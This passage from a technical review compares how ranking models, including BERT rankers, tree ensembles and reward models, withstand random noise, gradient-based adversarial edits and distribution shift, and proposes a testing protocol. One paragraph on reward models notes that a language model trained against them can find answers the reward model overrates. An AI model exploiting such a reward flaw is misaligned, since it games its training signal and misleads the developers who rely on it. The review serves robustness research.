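Shifts between query types within MS MARCO caused smaller drops in performance. Wu and colleagues trained models on queries of one type, such as questions about places, and tested them on another, such as questions about people. Across the 20 combinations of five types, the average drop was about 2% for QL, 6% for LambdaMART, 14% for BERT and 15% for ColBERT. Training ColBERT on all four other types halved its drop to about 7%, though this probably also gave it more training data. Each type had only 300 test queries, so the results for single combinations are noisy.

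### Whether one test predicts another

Comparing the eleven models across several tests shows whether the models that do well on one test also do well on another. Wu and colleagues also ran a test based on the student competition that Goren and colleagues studied. It measured how often the top document changed between rounds as students edited their texts to rank higher.

| Drop or instability under | Compared with | Rank correlation |
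|---|---|---|
| One typo | New collection, trained on MQ2007 | −0.53 |
| One typo | New collection, trained on Robust04 | −0.28 |
| Student edits | New collection, trained on MQ2007 | 0.42 |
| Student edits | New collection, trained on Robust04 | 0.14 |
| One typo | Student edits | −0.62 |

A positive number means that models more robust on one test tend to be more robust on the other. With eleven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.62 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Only the last of the five does, and one borderline result is weak evidence. The data don't support the idea that a model that withstands typos will also withstand a new collection.

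QL shows why a model can cope with a new collection but not with typos. It looks for exact word matches, which works about as well on news articles as on web pages but fails as soon as a letter is wrong. The typo test measures whether a model recognises a misspelled word, while the collection test measures whether what it learned from one set of documents still holds for another. Similarly, LambdaMART withstood typos better than any other accurate model but had the least stable rankings under the students' edits.

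The answer also depends on whether one compares drops in score or the resulting scores. If one ranks the models by their MRR after a typo and by their MRR after training on another collection, the correlations become positive, at 0.54 for MQ2007 and 0.30 for Robust04. Neither is significant, but the change of sign calls for caution, because a model that ranks well to begin with tends to score better on both tests even if it loses a larger share of its original score. Taori and colleagues addressed this problem for image classifiers by comparing networks of equal clean accuracy, but eleven rankers are too few for that method.

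The comparison with student edits has two further limits. The models in that test had been trained on a different web collection, so the test combines the effect of the edits with that of distribution shift. Also, about 87% of the students' documents were relevant, so a change at the top of the ranking often made little difference to a user.

Consistent performance across ordinary queries did not predict robustness in these tests either. BERT and ColBERT had the lowest variance across queries on all three collections, after adjustment for average performance, but they were among the models whose performance fell most with typos and on new collections.

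### Chosen words against random words

Unlike these tests, the attack in *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (Wang, Lyu and Anand, 2022) searches for the most harmful edit. It has full access to a BERT ranker and inserts a few words into a document. It uses the gradient of the score to make a linear estimate of how much each word in the vocabulary would raise or lower the score, then repeatedly replaces the inserted words with more effective ones until the score stops changing.

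Three chosen words lifted an average short web passage from the bottom half of a list of 100 into the top three. Three other words could push a passage from the top half to nearly the bottom. The same number of random words moved passages much less. In longer documents, five chosen words had a somewhat smaller effect, but still a large one compared with random words.

An attack moves the score more than noise does here because the attacker can choose each of the three changes from a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. In a ranker with hundreds of numerical features, the gap instead comes from many small changes adding up. Suppose the effects of random words on the score follow a normal distribution around zero. The most effective of 30,000 words then moves the score by about 4 standard deviations, and three such words together move it by about 12. Three random words partly cancel and typically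 move it by $\sqrt{3}\approx1.7$ standard deviations, about a seventh as much. If a few words had unusually large effects, the gap would be wider, and a random test would almost never draw those words.

Wang and colleagues found that the attacks kept choosing the same words for unrelated queries. When they inserted the five words the attacks used most often to demote documents into every top-ranked document, whatever the query, those documents fell by an average of 83 places. The ranker evidently treats some words as signs of irrelevance regardless of the query. Other words, many of them related to topics such as natural disasters, raised a document's rank for many different queries.

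This preference resembles reliance on a spurious feature, but the model does not appear to have learned it from its ranking data, because the recurring words are not frequent in the collection and have no strong statistical link with the relevance labels. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the preference comes from BERT's earlier training on general text. A rare word hardly affects ordinary performance, and it would affect performance on a new collection only if it were common there, as it might be in an archive of weather reports but not in most collections. An attack can therefore reveal a severe fault that has little bearing on natural shift.

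The attack does not require the edited text to read naturally, so an editor or a spam filter might catch some of these documents. It also needs access to the model's parameters, which outsiders seldom have. For both reasons, the result is a better estimate of $R_{\text{adv}}$ than of the risk a search engine faces in practice.

### Perturbation-invariant adversarial training

A less conspicuous attack replaces words in a document with synonyms. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, train rankers to resist it. They start by splitting the error of a ranker under attack into two parts:

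$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural ranking error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of documents that the model puts in the wrong position when nobody attacks. The boundary ranking error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it puts in the right position but that some allowed set of synonyms would move up by at least one place. Ordinary training reduces only the natural error, so an accurate ranker can still be easy to attack.

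These definitions are stricter than NDCG. If a model wrongly moves the last of 100 documents to the top and keeps the others in order, every document is in the wrong position and the natural error is 100%. The split is still useful because the boundary error has an upper bound that can be computed without relevance labels, so training can use unlabelled documents. Liu and colleagues prove that this error is at most the share of documents whose position some allowed substitution can change, whether or not that position was right.

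The training loss has a matching form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nat}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

The first term is an ordinary ranking loss on labelled data. The second compares the model's order for the original documents with its scores after an attack on some of them. One version uses the Plackett–Luce model, which turns scores into a probability for every possible order. It picks the first item with probability proportional to $e^{s}$, then picks the second from the remaining items in the same way, and so on. For an order $\pi$ of $n$ items, this gives

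$$P(\pi\mid s)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{e^{s_{\pi(j)}}}{\sum_{k=j}^{n}e^{s_{\pi(k)}}}.$$

The adversarial loss is $-\log P(\pi\mid s')$, where $\pi$ is the model's original order and $s'$ are the scores after the attack. It is small when the attacked scores still produce the original order by a clear margin. Standard adversarial training instead trains the model to rank attacked documents according to the labels.

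The experiments use MS MARCO passages, which average 58 words, and allow up to 20 substitutions. For each of 1,000 queries, Liu and colleagues attacked nine documents ranked between 11th and 100th. The table gives the results for a BERT ranker, and its MRR counts only the top ten positions. An attack counts as a success if the document rises by at least one place.

| Training | MRR, no attack | MRR, attacked | Attacks that succeed |
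|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1% |
| Random synonyms | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2% |
| Standard adversarial | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1% |
| Perturbation-invariant | 0.391 | 0.371 | 38.3% |

The second row shows training with random noise, in this case random synonyms, which few other ranking experiments compare with adversarial training. It achieved 78% of the reduction in successful attacks that standard adversarial training did, but only 40% of the improvement in MRR under attack. Training with random synonyms apparently stops many small promotions but fewer of the large ones that push a relevant document down. The comparison is not exact, because the two methods added different amounts of edited text and the random-synonym version used a different ranking loss.

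Both methods lowered MRR when there was no attack, just as adversarial training usually lowers image classifiers' accuracy on unperturbed images. The perturbation-invariant loss raised MRR slightly, but part of that gain may come from the extra unlabelled documents, which the ordinary ranker did not train on.

The main experiments do not include a new collection, so this gain is evidence about ordinary performance, not about $R_{\text{shift}}$. They also use the same kind of attack in training and testing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave other attacks for future work. In principle, training a model to ignore synonyms could help on a collection whose authors prefer different words, because that shift resembles the substitutions in training. It would not obviously help when the same words indicate relevance to one group of users but not another.

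### What a masking certificate covers

A ranker that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. In *RobustMask*, Liu and colleagues aim for a guarantee against every change to a limited number of words. Their smoothed ranker averages over many copies of a document, each with most of its words randomly masked. A certificate for the top $K$ means that changing at most $R$ words in a document outside the top $K$ cannot move it in, whatever the replacements are.

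The certificate does not cover edits to the query, documents that an attacker adds to the collection, or changes of order within the top $K$. It also does not show that the top $K$ documents are relevant, so a ranker could have certificates on a new collection and still rank its documents badly.

The guarantee comes from counting. If a document has $T$ words and the masks leave $k$ of them visible, the chance that at least one of $R$ changed words is visible is

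$$\Delta = 1-\binom{T-R}{k}\Big/\binom{T}{k}.$$

If a masked copy shows none of the changed words, it is identical to a masked copy of the original document. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the attack can raise the average score by at most $\Delta$, the probability that at least one changed word is visible. For a passage of 58 words with 6 visible, $\Delta$ is 0.10 for one changed word, 0.28 for three and 0.89 for seventeen (about 30% of the passage). The attack cannot raise the passage above the document in position $K$ if the passage's average score is at least $\Delta$ below that document's score.

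Liu and colleagues use a smaller bound, $\beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the average score of the attacked document's masked copies. They estimate $\beta$ from random masks on the original document, but an attacker can push it above the estimate by finding words that score unusually well. Only $\beta=1$ is safe against every possible replacement. For changes to 30% of a typical passage, this requires neighbouring documents' scores to differ by 0.89, which they seldom will. The published certificates at that level therefore probably depend on the estimate.

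The theorem as printed also contains an error, an extra factor of $1/\binom{T}{k}$. For example, suppose a document has two words and each copy shows one of them. If an attack changes one word and raises the score from 0 to 1 whenever that word is visible, the average score rises by 0.5, but the theorem allows a rise of at most 0.25. For a passage of normal length, the factor is so small that the theorem would certify almost any document against almost any attack. The published certificates are much more limited, so the software probably omits the factor.

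The method did well in tests against actual attacks, and these results do not depend on the theorem. With 90% of words masked, the success rate of keyword stuffing, which adds the query's words to a document, fell from 93% to 12% on a BERT ranker. The success rate of a synonym attack fell from 79% to 24%.

In the same experiment, adversarial training with PGD on BERT's word embeddings cut the success rate of the synonym attack from 79% to 38%, but raised the success rate of another attack, which inserts generated text, from 51% to 76%. It also lowered NDCG without an attack from 0.710 to 0.668. These figures come from only about 40 queries, but a rise of 25 percentage points is hard to dismiss. If resistance does not carry over from synonyms to inserted text, there is little reason to assume that it carries over to a new collection. The experiment does not measure that directly, because the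 test queries search the same collection of web passages as the training queries.

### Attack and shift in research on text search

The 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues uses one definition of robustness for both adversarial attacks and distribution shift. A ranker is $\delta$-robust if its performance on the top $K$ results differs by at most $\delta$ between the original test data and new test data, which can contain attacked documents or come from another domain. Because the definition uses the absolute difference, it treats improvement on the new data as a lack of robustness. It also treats a ranker as perfectly robust if it performs equally badly on both datasets.

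Despite the common definition, the survey covers attacks and distribution shift in separate sections, with different methods and open problems. For attacks, the open problems include defences against unknown methods and attacks on a whole search system rather than one component. For shift, they include the lack of common benchmarks that cover several kinds of new data. The survey notes that most work on shift concerns dense retrievers, which find candidates by comparing a vector for the query with a vector for each document. It calls for more work on the rankers that then order those candidates. Many of the attacks and defences, including all those described above, concern these rankers, so the evidence on attacks and the evidence on shift often come from different kinds of model.

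The BestIR benchmark, which accompanies the survey, collects datasets for both subjects and would make joint tests easier. Such tests matter for the large language models that now also rank search results. According to the survey, these models can respond inconsistently to slight changes in wording and may do worse in domains that their training data cover poorly. In Wu and colleagues' results, QL lost about a third of its MRR to query edits but almost none to new collections. This is a reason to measure the two weaknesses separately, since an average over both would hide which one a model has.

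### Reward models and noise in the labels

Reward models are also rankers: they score candidate answers to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train a language model to give better answers. The reward model's own training data are usually pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. The standard loss is the pairwise loss from RankNet, with the preferred answer as the better item.

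The three tests of robustness therefore apply to reward models. Rewording an answer at random without changing its meaning is a noise test. Searching for the rewording that changes the score most is an adversarial test, and taking prompts or answers from a new source is a test under natural shift. Training a language model to produce answers with high scores adds another risk, because the language model can find answers that the reward model overrates, much as an adversary would. Its answers also drift away from those in the reward model's training data, so the reward model is exposed to adversarial search and distribution shift at the same time.

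Errors in the preferences change the labels $y$ in the training data but not the features $X$, so a method that tolerates them need not tolerate a reworded answer. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) study this kind of noise in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*. They train the language model directly on ranked lists of answers instead of pairs. This makes the model a ranker of its own answers, where an answer's score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under a fixed reference model.

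Their loss assumes that an adversary may replace the recorded ranking $\sigma^*$ with others, up to a total probability of $\rho$. If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the Plackett–Luce loss for a ranking $\sigma$, the worst case is

$$\ell_{\text{rob}}=(1-\rho)\,\ell(\sigma^*)+\rho\,\max_{\sigma}\ell(\sigma).$$

Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking lists the answers from the lowest score to the highest. A single sort therefore finds it, without checking every possible ranking, of which there are over 3.6 million for ten answers.

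For example, suppose three answers have scores $2a$, $a$ and 0, and the recorded ranking agrees with them. The loss for the reverse order is then exactly $3a$ higher, so the robust loss equals the ordinary loss plus $3\rho a$. The ordinary loss always falls as the score gaps grow, but with $\rho=0.05$ the robust loss is lowest when neighbouring scores are about 2.6 apart and rises beyond that. The method thus stops the model from becoming too confident in any one ranking, which is sensible if some rankings are wrong. It does not limit how much a reworded answer can change the scores relative to the gaps between them, and that ratio determines whether the order flips.

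Wu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four ranked answers per prompt. They corrupted the training rankings in two ways and tested on correct ones. The table shows Kendall's $\tau$ for a language model with 8 billion parameters. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs of answers in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Training rankings | Pairs | Lists, ordinary loss | Lists, $\rho=0.05$ | Lists, $\rho=0.10$ |
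|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Two closest answers swapped in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| A lower-ranked answer moved to the top of every list | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With $\rho=0.05$, the robust loss did slightly worse than the ordinary loss when the training rankings were correct, and it helped most when they had a wrong answer at the top. In that case $\tau$ was still only 0.146, which means that 57% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 55% for the ordinary loss. With $\rho=0.10$, the robust loss did worse than the ordinary loss even though every training ranking contained a serious error. A model with 0.6 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The benefit evidently depends on tuning $\rho$, and some of it may be due to chance.

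In a second experiment, the language model generated four answers to each prompt during training, and a fixed reward model ranked them. These rankings contain the reward model's own mistakes instead of artificial ones. GPT-4 then compared the 8-billion-parameter model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The model won 28.9% of comparisons after training with $\rho=0.05$ and 23.8% after training with the ordinary loss. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 256 prompts, so the difference is about 13 prompts and could be chance. The experiment measures whether training can tolerate a reward model's mistakes, not how many more mistakes the reward model makes when the answers are reworded or come from a new source.

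## How to run noise and adversarial tests so that they can be compared

Several of the experiments on rankers compared changes of unequal size. For example, the multi-step attacks on recommenders had a larger budget than the single-step attack, and the noise that Sotudian and colleagues added was mostly a constant shift. Such mismatches are easy to make because $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$ measure different things.

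### Matching the sizes

The noise level $\sigma$ is the typical change to one feature, while an $\ell_2$ budget limits the length of the whole vector of changes. For one item with 700 features, the sizes are as follows.

| Change to the item | $\ell_2$ length | Largest change to any feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.1$ | 2.65 | about 0.33 |
| Uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 | 1.53 | just under 0.1 |
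| $\ell_2$ attack, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.1 | at most 0.1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | up to 2.65 | 0.1 |

Setting $\sigma=\varepsilon$ can hide the whole difference between noise and an $\ell_2$ attack. On a linear scorer, both then typically move the score by the same amount, even though the noise vector is 26 times as long as the attack vector. A tester who missed this difference in length would conclude that random errors do about as much harm as deliberately chosen ones.

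Setting $\sigma=\varepsilon/\sqrt d$, which is 0.0038 here, fixes this. Franceschi and colleagues include this scaling in their definition by giving white noise a variance of $1/d$ per feature, so that its typical length is 1 before scaling. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, uniform noise over the same range is a better match than Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$ has the same $\ell_2$ length as the $\ell_\infty$ attack, but about 32% of its changes to individual features exceed the attack's limit.

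The features also need a common scale. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) warns that a single $\varepsilon$ can mislead when features have very different distributions, as text-matching scores and raw click counts do. One solution is to choose a scale $s_j$ for each feature, such as its typical measurement error. The noise then has standard deviation $\sigma s_j$, and the attack must satisfy

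$$\sqrt{\sum_j (\delta_j/s_j)^2}\le\varepsilon.$$

Scher and Trügler also let the noise differ from item to item, since a temperature sensor may be less accurate on hot days than on cold ones. The noise in click counts varies too. If clicks arrive independently, a count of 10 has a random error of about 32%, compared with 1% for a count of 10,000.

### Impossible items and changed relevance

Some perturbations produce items that could not exist, so *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) defines robustness as the length of the smallest harmful change that keeps the input within a permitted set, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. A fair comparison applies the same limits to the noise.

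Clipping noisy values to a permitted range reduces the length of the noise vector. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise with $\sigma$ up to 0.8 to handwritten digits and clipped every pixel to between 0 and 1. At the highest noise level, clipping reduces the root-mean-square change to a black pixel from 0.8 to 0.46. The same problem affects ranking features at the end of their range, so testers should measure the noise vector's length after clipping.

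Features with two possible values need a different kind of perturbation. Scher and Trügler suggest a table of probabilities for switching from each category to each of the others. If the noise flips each of 48 two-valued features with probability 1/16, it flips three on average, and a comparable adversary may choose any three to flip. Perturbations should also preserve dependencies between features. If a page's total link count is the sum of its internal and external links, the tester should perturb those two counts and recompute the total.

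A perturbation may also change the right answer. *RobustBench* uses established budgets, which researchers chose so that an image's true label should stay the same, and Ford and colleagues make the same assumption about noise. That assumption is harder to justify in ranking, because the features are often evidence of relevance. Suppose a page's title-match score rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The page's relevance has not changed if the crawler misread it, but the page deserves a higher rank if the seller now stocks what the user wants and has updated the title to say so. In that second case, NDCG computed with the old grades would count the improvement as an error.

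Real documents provide a rough check on the budget $\varepsilon$. The budget is too large if an irrelevant document lies within $\varepsilon$ of a highly relevant one for the same query, because a permitted change can then turn one's features into the other's, and no ranker could be right about both.

### What an average leaves out

If many lists have grades 2, 1 and 0 like the earlier one, swapping the top two items in 5% of them lowers average NDCG by 0.010, the same amount as swapping the bottom two in 28% of them. A user would notice the top swaps but probably not the bottom ones. How often the top item changes is therefore worth reporting alongside average NDCG, for both noise and attacks.

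The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues measure how often images stay correctly classified under noise, counting only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying this rate by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all images classified correctly under noise. The table shows this calculation for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.1 per pixel.

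| Training | Clean accuracy | Stay right, noise 0.03 | Right overall, noise 0.03 | Stay right, noise 0.1 | Right overall, noise 0.1 | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 61.7% | 58.5% | 0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 82.3% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 96.6% | 81.0% | 46.3% |

Under mild noise, adversarial training looks best of the three if one counts only the images the model got right before noise was added. Over all images, it is the worst by about 9 points, and it is the best only when the noise is stronger. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training improves robustness to noise "for free" therefore depends, at least for mild noise, on leaving out the errors the model makes on clean images.

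The reversal between 0.03 and 0.1 is another reason to test several sizes. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposes plotting a model's error under attack as a function of $\varepsilon$, and error under noise is worth plotting against $\sigma$ in the same way. In the experiment on noisy digits, small networks trained with a method called CAD were slightly more accurate at $\sigma=0.32$ than those trained with Mixup, at 94.1% to 93.2%. At $\sigma=0.40$ the Mixup networks were ahead, at 84.1% to 78.7%.

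### How an attack can miss a weakness

An attack may fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. Suppose a ranker rounds every feature to two decimal places before scoring. A tiny change to a feature then almost never changes the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. An adversary who raises the features by 0.01 can still flip the order.

Large scores can cause the same failure. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the ranking unchanged but turns a gap of 0.5 into 500. The slope of the pairwise loss is then about $e^{-500}$, which rounds to zero in the usual 32-bit arithmetic. Attacking the score gap directly avoids this problem. *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack, which includes a version of PGD whose loss does not depend on the scale of the scores, and a search that needs no gradients. The benchmark also excludes models with zero gradients, random components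 or an optimisation loop inside the model, because no standard attack measures their robustness reliably.

Transferred attacks, like the one Sotudian and colleagues computed against a linear regression, have a different weakness. A ranker can survive such an attack just by differing from the model the tester attacked.

### Attacks on tree ensembles

Boosted trees are common in ranking, but gradients are useless for attacking them because the model's score changes only in jumps. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains that each tree compares one feature with a threshold at every branching point until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a number. The model adds up the numbers from all its trees, so the score stays constant until some feature crosses a threshold.

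Testers can instead find the smallest harmful change by exact search, but the running time can grow exponentially with the number of trees. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) proposes a faster approximate search. All inputs that reach the same leaf in every tree form a box and get the same score. The search starts from any input that the model gets wrong. Among the boxes that differ from the current box in the leaf of a single tree, and that the model still gets wrong, it moves to the one nearest the original input. It repeats this until no such move shortens the distance.

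On a handwritten-digit model with 200 trees for each of ten classes, the methods compared as follows.

| Method | Size of the change found, relative to the smallest possible | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 1 | 375 seconds |
| Search through leaves | 2.1 | 0.24 seconds |
| Cube, a random search | 4.0 | 4.4 seconds |
| HSJA, using only the model's answers | 8.4 | 1.8 seconds |
| SignOPT, using only the model's answers | 13.9 | 3.7 seconds |

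Someone who relied on SignOPT would overestimate the size of the changes the model can withstand by a factor of almost 14. This error is of the same order of magnitude as the difference between noise and attack that the test is meant to measure.

The search applies directly to a pair of items when only the lower one can change. If the upper item's score is 2.0, the lower item overtakes it when its leaf values add up to more than 2.0, so the problem is ordinary binary classification. For larger models, *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* replaces the trees with a smooth approximation and follows its gradient. The tester then has to check the result on the original trees.

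### Noise as a check on defences

A noise test can reveal a defence that works only by stopping the attack from finding errors. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet classifiers, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing. Other researchers had already shown that these defences made gradients vanish without moving errors further from the input. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. If the decision boundary is nearly flat, a defence that moves it further away should also make errors under noise rarer, so a gain under attack without a gain under noise is suspicious.

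The noise check can wrongly cast doubt on a network or wrongly pass one. The adversarially trained digit network resisted small attacks but did worse under noise, which would have counted against it. In PRBench, a network trained on the worst of its random perturbations handled noise better than an ordinary network, so it would have passed. It had 33.5% accuracy under PGD with 20 steps but 0% under a different attack with 20 steps, so only the second attack exposed its weakness.

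### Tests between the average and the worst case

Average noise may be too easy a test and the worst case too strict, so researchers have defined tests in between. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, take a loss $L$ and a distribution $\mu$ of perturbations, and compute

$$\|L\|_{\mu,q}=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\,L(f(x+\delta),y)^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

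With $q=1$ this is the average loss under noise. As $q$ grows, high losses count for more, and in the limit only the highest loss matters. (This $q$ is unrelated to the norm that measures a perturbation's size.) If the loss is 1 on 99% of draws and 100 on the other 1%, the result is 2.0 for $q=1$, 63 for $q=10$ and 95 for $q=100$. For a ranker, $1-\mathrm{NDCG}$ could serve as the loss.

On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues found that the best training method depends on $q$. The last column shows the loss under PGD.

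| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The adversarially trained network has the highest average loss, but its loss hardly varies across perturbations, so it has the lowest loss from $q=100$ upwards. The loss at large $q$ is hard to estimate by plain sampling. With 500 random draws, the estimate for the ordinary network at $q=1000$ was 1.22 instead of 4.99, because the draws missed the rare high losses. Rice and colleagues instead use a sampler that gradually concentrates on perturbations with high loss. Their measure shows how performance changes as rare bad cases count for more, but no value of $q$ corresponds to an obvious practical requirement.

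Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use a parameter that is easier to interpret. They choose a tolerance $\rho$ and count an input as robust if the model is right on at least a fraction $1-\rho$ of random perturbations:

$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\Big[\Pr_{\delta}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)\ge 1-\rho\Big].$$

For a ranker, ProbAcc at $\rho=0.01$ could be the share of queries on which the right item stays on top in at least 99% of draws. It suits a company that can accept a known failure rate on each query. A high ProbAcc does not show that a model can withstand an adversary. On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues' training method reached a ProbAcc of 88.6% at $\rho=0.01$, better than any other method they tried, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.7%.

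Their theory helps to explain the contrast. For two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier, the accuracy lost by requiring robustness to all but a fraction $\rho$ of perturbations shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, however small $\rho$ is. The loss from requiring robustness to every perturbation does not shrink. The linear gap between noise and attack therefore also appears in the accuracy lost by defending against them.

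Estimating ProbAcc accurately can take more than 100 draws per query. With 100 draws and $\rho=0.01$, a query passes if at most one draw fails, so a query with a true failure rate of 2%, twice the allowed rate, would still pass 40% of the time.

When failures are rarer still, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate their probability in stages. Their method needs a function $s(x)$ that reaches zero when the model fails. For a ranker, this could be the best rival's score minus the top item's. The method draws, say, 10,000 perturbations and keeps the 10% that come closest to failure. It copies these back up to 10,000, moves each copy at random without letting it fall below the level reached so far, and repeats. The probability of failure is the product

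$$\Pr(s\ge0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}\big),$$

where the levels $L_k$ rise from $-\infty$ to 0. Nine stages of one in ten give a probability of one in a billion. For the linear scorer whose gap was 20 standard deviations, it would take about 89.

Webb and colleagues tried this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide and has 172 known kinds of failure. Ten billion plain random draws missed eight of them, while the staged method found an example of every one. The method estimates how often a failure would happen by chance, even when failures are extremely rare. They acknowledge that an adversary may still find errors in a region too small for the method to detect.

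### A protocol for one ranker

Suppose a ranker uses 400 continuous features on a common scale, and the test set has 1,000 queries with 25 documents each. Both the noise and the attack may move each document's feature vector by at most $\varepsilon$ in $\ell_2$ distance. The tester first records each query's NDCG and top document before changing any features.

The noise test uses lengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, which correspond to $\sigma$ from 0.005 to 0.25. Rescaling each document's draw to exactly the intended length keeps the noise within the budget. With 1,000 draws per query, the ranker must compute 150 million scores, which takes little compute for boosted trees but a lot for a large language model. The results at each length are the average NDCG and the share of draws in which the top document changes.

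The attack uses the same lengths as the noise and takes 100 steps from each of ten random starting points. For an $\ell_2$ budget, each step follows the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length, rather than the gradient's signs. Because the loss is a substitute for NDCG, the tester computes NDCG at every step and keeps the lowest value. For a ranker made of trees, the tester uses the search through leaves instead. Harm should grow with the budget, and an attack is broken if it still does no harm when the budget is large enough for documents to swap features.

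For each query, the worst of the 1,000 noise draws gives a result between those of a typical draw and the attack. On the linear scorer with $\|w\|_2=1$ and changes of length 0.5 to the lower item, one draw typically moves the score by 0.025, the worst of 1,000 moves it by about 0.08, and the attack moves it by 0.5. The table shows how to interpret the combinations of results at one length.

| Average noise | Worst of 1,000 draws | Attack | Likely meaning |
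|---|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Little harm | Great harm | Harmful changes exist, but chance seldom produces them. The risk depends on whether anyone can choose the changes. |
| Little harm | Great harm | Great harm | Failures are uncommon but will occur in ordinary use. At one in 1,000, a site with 10 million queries a day has 10,000 of them. |
| Great harm | Great harm | Great harm | Ordinary errors in the data are already a problem, with or without an adversary. |
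| Little harm | Great harm | Little harm | The attack is broken, since a random draw within the same budget did more damage. |
| Little harm | Little harm | Little harm | The ranker withstood these tests at this size. A stronger attack or a larger budget may still break it. |

The tester can also use the noise curve to find how long the noise vector must be to do as much harm as the attack. In the earlier linear examples, noise had to be five to nine times as long as the attack to displace the top item even once in a hundred draws, so a ratio close to 1 suggests a weak attack.

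The tester should report results separately for each source of natural shift, such as queries from a later month or another country. These shifts have no perturbation length to match across tests, and averaging their results with those of the perturbation tests would hide which problem the ranker has. Each shift requires relevance grades from the new setting. The tester should also run a baseline ranker on the same queries, because they may be harder than the original ones, and should not use these data to train the ranker or choose $\varepsilon$.

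If an adversarially trained ranker beats an ordinary one under attack but has a lower NDCG in the new country, the ordinary ranker is the better choice there unless someone is likely to attack it. If a ranker passes every perturbation test but does much worse than the baseline in the new country, the shift probably lies outside the perturbation budget. For example, a feature such as clicks may no longer be related to relevance. Further noise tests and attacks on the old data will not show which feature is responsible, but comparing how each feature relates to the relevance grades in the two countries might.
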